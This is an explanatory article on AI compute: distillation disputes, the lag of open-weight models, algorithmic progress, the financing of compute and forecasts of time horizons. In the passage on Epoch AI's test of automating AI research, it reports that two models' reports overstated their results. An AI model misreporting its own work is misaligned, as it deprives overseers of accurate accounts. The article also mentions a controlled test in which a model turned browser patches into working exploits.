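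The 7-billion-parameter model is nearly as good as R1 on MATH but scores 22 points lower on GPQA. Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range of tasks, distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. The evidence is patchy. For instance, people preferred GPT-5 to the much cheaper GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time, but the smaller model does considerably worse on some benchmarks.

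Distillation became a dispute between governments in September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese AI companies of practising it on an industrial scale (Moon, 2026, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (The New Indian Express, 2026). *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) dates the alleged practice back to at least 2024.

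China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. It said that distillation is a neutral technique American companies also use, that Washington was applying a double standard, and that China would retaliate against any measures based on the claim (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The two governments disagree partly about whether the practice is wrong, and a count of exchanges does not show how much the Chinese models gained from them. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubts that distillation explains the latest progress. In *GLM-5.3*, he writes that it is "really not a distillation story" when a Z.ai model beats Moonshot's Kimi K3 on many benchmarks with about a third as many parameters.

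### Could a $1,000 model catch up?

All these companies spend far more than an individual could. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that even a developer whose budget never grows will end up close to the frontier. They use a scaling law for models trained at the best split of size and data:

L = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

Here C is effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra FLOP. Two developers start with $1,000 each, enough for 10²⁰ FLOP. For both of them, a dollar buys 1.4 times as many FLOP each year and better methods make each FLOP worth 2.8 times as much, so the "meek" developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year. The frontier developer also spends 3.57 times as much each year, which brings its growth to 14-fold. With these assumptions, the formula gives:

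| Years | Frontier budget | Meek model's loss above 1.7 | Frontier model's loss above 1.7 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 6 | $2.1 million | 0.239 | 0.073 | 0.166 |
| 12 | $4.3 billion | 0.067 | 0.006 | 0.061 |

The gap in loss peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, because the frontier model has little avoidable loss left. By year 12, the frontier developer spends over four million times as much as the other developer for a loss only 0.061 lower. That difference may still matter, since Chinchilla's loss was about 0.08 lower than Gopher's and it scored nearly eight points higher on MMLU.

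The same equations imply that the meek developer falls further behind in time, by almost half a year every year. It needs 1.9 years to make the progress the frontier makes in one, so in year 12 its model matches the frontier of year 6. Whether this counts as catching up depends on whether a user cares about the remaining errors or about having the newest abilities.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the pattern in real models, with mixed results. Among models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, the best quickly narrowed the gap with the overall leader on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For models with a fixed training budget, they could rely only on parameter counts, and the gap looked constant or growing. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year, but companies spend far more than $1,000 to train them.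 The theory assumes that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can teach a model things not in that text.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, narrows the claim. It proves that convergence is certain for any measure with a maximum, such as a test score, but not for most measures without one. Suppose a task fails if any of its steps fails, and a model gets each step wrong with a small probability ε. The longest task it completes half the time has about 0.69 ÷ ε steps. A follower with a 1% error rate manages about 69 steps, and a leader with a 0.1% error rate manages about 690. If both cut their error rates tenfold, the difference in accuracy per step falls from 0.9 percentage points to 0.09, but the leader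 can still handle tasks ten times as long.

Users who want short tasks done reliably will therefore notice less and less difference between the leader and the follower, while those who want ever longer tasks done will keep paying for the leader. Fogelson and colleagues assume in their model that everyone shares improvements, and they add that secret methods would slow the follower's progress.

### The lag in months

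Researchers usually measure how far followers lag by studying open-weight models, because many of these come from companies with less compute. For each open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds when a public closed model first reached the same score on a general index. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison using its Capabilities Index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of task that models can complete.

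Two sources estimate how far open-weight models lag in cybersecurity: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI. *How far behind are open models?* compares benchmarks with public questions to ones with secret questions.

| Measured by | Ability | Lag of the best open model |
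|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Raschka ranks Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amazon has plenty of chips, but compute does not guarantee a good model, and Amazon rents much of its capacity to others.

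Most of these figures probably understate the lag. Epoch AI counts an open model as caught up if its score plausibly matches a closed model's within the margin of error. Requiring a higher score would raise the average lag from four months to six. Developers of closed models also keep some of their strongest models private. The difference between results on public and private benchmarks suggests that developers of open models tune them more closely to familiar tests.

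The lag is still shorter than a tenfold compute gap would suggest. At Gundlach and colleagues' rates, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, the same methods and the same rate of compute growth would trail by about ten months. A lag of three to seven months corresponds to a two- to fivefold gap. Followers therefore seem to make up a factor of two to five in compute through better methods, copying and distillation, which is close to Epoch AI's guess. If the frontier advances more slowly than those rates imply, they make up more.

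### Staying close to the front

A follower can match an earlier model and still trail the leader. On a set of benchmarks in SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o 95.5, but GPT-4o was seven months old by then and OpenAI had moved on to o1. This lag hardly matters to many buyers. Interconnects describes a cycle in which closed models make new and more valuable tasks possible, and open models then make each task much cheaper.

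Distillation also requires a stronger model to learn from. Leading companies could reserve their best models for themselves or for chosen customers, though they would give up revenue by doing so. Even with distillation, Epoch AI expects followers to need their own large-scale RL, with the tasks and environments it requires. GLM-5.3's results suggest that at least one follower can do this.

Doubts about benchmarks are more serious, because a distilled model can do well on the tests its developer had in mind and poorly on other tasks. Lambert finds closed models more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores, according to a summary in 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models mid 2026*. But followers' models can also do difficult practical work. In an October 2026 controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six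 versions that had not yet received them, at roughly $1,000 each.

Copying also barely reduces the cost of serving users. A follower with ten times as many users needs about ten times as many chips, however it learned to build the model. Stewart reports that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

Followers can reduce the hardware they need by publishing the weights and letting cloud companies elsewhere run the model on their own chips. But the developer may then earn less from its work, and it learns less from its users. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Lambert expects that closed companies may pull ahead by training directly on user feedback, and he thinks the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability.

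Lambert was surprised that the leaders' greater compute had not already widened their lead. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that this is because the relative gap in compute has not changed much either. It thinks American data centres and export controls could widen that gap in the near term, and that China is unlikely to narrow it much in the next two or three years. Z.ai's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be growing. By contrast, Mozilla's figures show that the length of task open models can complete has doubled every 3.9 months, against every 5.5 months for closed models. But Mozilla has long campaigned for open software, and a difference in growth rates over so short a period may not last.

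## Whether the frontier can advance without more compute

Followers save compute because another company has already shown what works. The companies in front have to find that out for themselves, and they spend tens of billions of dollars a year on compute. The case for spending even more has three premises:

1. A model's ability rises with the logarithm of its training compute, so equal gains take equal multiples of compute.
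2. Developers find better methods through costly experiments, and some methods show their value only in large runs.
3. Serving users and generating synthetic data need the same chips as training.

If all three are true, a company can stay ahead only by using more and more compute.

Evidence for steady returns to compute goes back to Kaplan and colleagues, whose power laws for loss held in some cases across more than seven orders of magnitude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern for ability. Scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rise almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. A tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points, whether it starts from 10²⁴ FLOP or 10²⁵.

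*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) adopts the strongest form of the premise about experiments, treating compute as the only input to finding better algorithms. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, which buys compute, which produces better AI. Research now also needs inference. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for coding by its own models had grown 100-fold in six months.

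### Getting the same result with less compute

The logarithmic rule describes the effect of compute when methods stay the same, but methods keep improving. Researchers measure this algorithmic progress by how much less compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. In image recognition, the compute needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or 1.7-fold a year. For language models, the Epoch AI study *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that it fell about threefold a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimated 3.5-fold for all stages of training, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI raised the estimate to tenfold in February 2026.

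The last column of the table shows how fast ability would rise if training compute stopped growing after increasing 4.3-fold a year, the long-run trend. This assumes that methods would keep improving as fast as before and that ability depends on compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Speed of progress left without compute growth |
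|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 22% |
| Matching GPT-2, 2019–2026 | 2.5-fold | 39% |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 43% |
| All training, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 46% |
| All training, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 61% |

On these figures the frontier could advance without more compute, at somewhere between a fifth and three-fifths of its former speed.

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher who worked at the AI company Cohere, thinks compute matters even less than this. Her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* points out that small models now routinely beat much larger, older ones. For example, Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23 with 8 billion outperforms BLOOM with 176 billion. Hooker credits methods that add little training compute, such as learning from a stronger model's output, reasoning before answering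 and looking up documents. Her earlier paper *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) raised similar doubts about laws that single out models by their training compute.

She argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, and that the results for performance on actual tasks are "murky or inconsistent" (essay quoted in Dubach, 2026, *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*). *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) also says that clear laws exist only for pretraining loss, and adds that the industry has kept changing what it scales, from parameters to data, then to RL and the length of reasoning.

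In a 2025 lecture, *The changing space of optimization*, Hooker also asked what the extra parameters are for. Researchers can remove 90% of the parameters of ResNet-50, an image model, and lose only about 3% of its performance, mostly on rare examples. She concludes that developers spend enormous sums teaching models a small part of their data. She thinks the money would do more if spent on selecting and generating better data, using more compute when models answer, and designing better interfaces. In one experiment from her lab, training on 30% of a dataset gave better results than training on all of it.

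Other critics base their argument on the scaling laws. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* calculates that halving a model's test loss takes about a million times more compute. The 51-fold figure given earlier is much lower because it covers only the part of the loss that a better model could remove. Because returns to compute diminish, Gundlach and colleagues expect "meek" models with small budgets to approach the frontier.

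Hooker's examples overstate how much compute small models save because they compare parameter counts. Developers now train small models on far more text, so the gap in training compute is narrower than the gap in size. Two of her alternatives, synthetic data and longer answers, also need compute, so they are reasons to use less compute on larger models, but not necessarily less overall. Customers may also pay for a frontier model because they need it for the rare and difficult cases that small models handle less well.

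OpenAI's models provide some evidence for each side. The table uses scores and compute estimates from Epoch AI and the slope of 6.5 from Cunningham and colleagues.

| Step | Growth in training compute | Rise in score | Rise expected from compute | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5, 29 months | 3.1-fold | 24 points | 7 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, 13 months | 14-fold | 19 points | 17 points | 2 points |

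Better methods account for most of the first step, as Hooker would expect, and compute for most of the second. The split is rough because the compute estimates are uncertain. If Astra used half the estimated compute, the remainder in the second row would rise to 6 points. The slope may also overstate the effect of compute, because it comes from comparing models that also differ in their methods. The pattern still fits the earlier account that post-training was for a time the cheaper way to improve models. Transformer adds that companies also needed time to build data centres.

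GPT-5's final training run was smaller, but OpenAI's experiments were using more compute, so the smaller run does not show that OpenAI could have made the same progress with less compute overall.

### Gains that appear only at scale

If a new method saves the same proportion of compute in every run, a company can benefit from it without using more compute. If it saves a larger proportion in larger runs, part of what looks like algorithmic progress is the effect of more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested which is true for the improvements made between 2012 and 2023.

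The researchers first changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing LSTMs, an older design, with transformers, gave a 21.7-fold gain, but combining the changes in one model gave only a 7.9-fold gain. With generous allowances for other innovations, such as better data, the total for small models stayed below 100-fold. Epoch AI had estimated a 22,000-fold gain for the same period.

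They trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes to explain the gap. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target loss and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Its advantage grew because its loss fell faster as compute increased. They then extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Estimated saving at 2023 compute |
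|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold |
| From Kaplan and colleagues' split of model size and data to the Chinchilla split | 3.7-fold |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

The first two changes make up 88% of the total, measured logarithmically. Their benefit grows with scale, so a developer who had kept training small models would have gained little from either.

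This also makes the rate of progress depend on which model is the baseline. Suppose a company trains ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers and changes nothing else. Their efficiency grows 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer, which means no progress against that baseline. An estimate that efficiency grows threefold a year, measured against old models, therefore does not guarantee any further gain over today's models.

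The largest models in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total when the researchers varied the difference in scaling exponents by 25% either way. But the earlier Epoch AI study also allowed those exponents to change and found the effect negligible. Gundlach and colleagues left out most work on data and everything since 2023, including reasoning models. They cite one estimate that the shift to reasoning reduces the pretraining compute needed tenfold but requires more compute for inference.

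Cunningham and colleagues show what the finding could mean for a company whose compute stops growing. In an extreme version of their model,

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms do nothing until the company gets more compute. But they also suggest another reading. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their employers kept building larger models. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that help at a fixed size. The historical record can't show how many of those exist, because frontier compute has never stopped growing.

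Scale also matters for discovering better methods. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that works well in large training runs can look unimpressive, or even harmful, in small ones. A company without the compute for large tests might never learn that such a method works.

### Can more researchers replace more compute?

A company short of chips could hire more people, or use AI as researchers, to choose and design its experiments better. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to measure how well this works. They describe research effort F as a combination of compute K and labour L:

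F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ sets the weight of compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits research effort, however much labour is added. For example, with σ at 0.5 and equal weights, even a million times more labour can only double research effort. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* states the objection to progress through software alone in the same terms.

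Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. They had 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024, and two versions of the calculation gave opposite answers.

| How the calculation counts compute | Estimate of σ | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| As total research compute | 2.58 | Labour can replace compute |
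| As the number of experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10, statistically no different from 0 | Labour is useless without more experiments |

The difference arises because frontier models keep growing. A company may have far more research compute than it had five years ago, yet be able to run no more experiments at the size of its latest model than it could then. Which calculation is right depends on whether small experiments predict what happens in large runs, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that they sometimes don't.

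Both estimates are weak evidence. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, because they had a figure only for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, which particularly weakens the second estimate. Later work by Epoch AI found that experiments took most of OpenAI's research budget, which casts doubt on the one-third figure itself.

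AI systems that can do research would matter most, because a company could run many copies of them. In October 2026 Epoch AI tested this ability in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' reports overstated these results. Two newer models that already knew of the human method did better but still did not match it. This was only one task, but it suggests that adding AI labour did not yet replace the human insight behind new methods.

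AI does make human researchers more productive, and Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this could keep progress accelerating with no additional compute or staff. Their condition is

return to research × productivity gain per index point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the ratio of growth in algorithmic efficiency to growth in research effort. Both have grown about threefold a year, so the return is about 1. Each additional point on the Capabilities Index would then have to raise research productivity by about 15% to keep progress from slowing without more compute. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after the index had risen roughly 16 points since February 2025. That is about 9% a point, or roughly 0.56 of the required gain. At that rate, progress would continue without more compute, but it would keep slowing down.

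Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from the staff's own judgement. They also think the gain per point is increasing, so the condition could be met later. Their calculation gives reason to doubt that software alone was driving the acceleration in 2026, but it does not show how long that doubt will remain justified.

### Who pays for more compute

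Anthropic has $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, 13 times its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Spread evenly over ten years, they would come to about $90 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic was then spending on compute, so the company has in effect committed to keep growing.

Lenders have so far been willing to help pay for compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for a project that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Most of the money pays for Google's AI chips. A separate company borrows it, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the chips, and Broadcom, which helps make the chips, covers most of any remaining loss.

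| Debt for chips | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| First senior part | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government debt | Yes |
| Second senior part | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| Junior part | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The difference of 2.75 percentage points between the last two rows would come to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Broadcom's promise is worth at most that much, because the difference also reflects the senior lenders' right to be repaid first. Another $15.2 billion in loans to five companies pays for data centres, and Google has promised to cover part of the rent if the tenant defaults.

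Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. The evidence is good for projects of this size, but $895 billion is 18 times as much. The guarantees also come from companies that profit from selling AI chips. If demand for AI fell, Broadcom and Google could lose orders just when they had to honor their guarantees.

Revenue has grown fast enough to support the borrowing. You and Bye report that the combined annualized revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. They think this growth could come from more people adopting what AI can already do, which will eventually level off, or from new demand created by each advance in ability. If it kept tripling every year, frontier AI revenue would match the size of today's world economy in about six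 years, so either growth will slow before then or AI will transform the economy.

The supply of compute sets an earlier limit, because OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep taking a larger share of the world's chips for long. Epoch AI says that for their compute to keep growing fourfold a year after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even with chips getting cheaper. Capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI began to dramatically speed up economic growth.

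Money can't remove every obstacle to building data centres. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 US projects in the first three months of 2026.

### If compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues forecast the effect of a slowdown on time horizons, the length of software task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. The evaluation group METR, which devised the measure, found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the forecasting model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A, which improves according to

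rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments, λ sets how much it helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that its growth rate is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. That rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow together, so A's growth rate (measured in logarithms) settles at λ/β times that of E. Training compute and experiments have grown at similar rates, and the result is a simple rule:

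growth in time horizon = constant × growth in compute

If compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of this by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where methods stay nearly the same. A single slope relating training compute to horizons accounted for 91% of the variation in horizons, and 95% after an adjustment for how the developers divided compute between model size and data. This supports the link between training compute and horizons, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The comparison does not test the claim that algorithmic progress requires only experiments.

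They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. An 80% success rate on month-long tasks would come seven years later than the old trend implies. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

Progress has been much faster than the trend behind these dates. METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The old trend would have taken them from about an hour in March 2025 to 7 hours by then. Public models reached up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks. If that pace holds, models will reach a working month, about 170 hours, in the autumn of 2027.

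The faster pace conflicts with the rule as well as the dates. A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year, up from 3.3-fold. OpenAI's compute and horizons grew at nearly the same rate until 2025, so under the rule, compute would also have to grow about tenfold a year, but the company's capacity has been growing only about fourfold. Something else must have contributed, perhaps reinforcement learning, better data or the use of AI in research, none of which appears separately in the forecast. The change of tasks may also explain part of the difference.

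METR's figures don't refute the forecast of a slowdown, because compute was still growing quickly when time horizons began to grow faster. Other forecasters also expect compute to grow more slowly late this decade. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that the largest training systems have been growing about 3.55-fold a year and argues that this pace will not last.

Even with a flat budget, a company could keep enlarging its training runs, because a dollar buys 1.39 times as much computing each year, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in the post. If compute growth fell from 3.55-fold to 1.39-fold a year, progress would slow to about a quarter of its previous pace by Whitfill and colleagues' rule, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would become about 14 months. That is still fast, but further progress would depend on cheaper chips and better methods.
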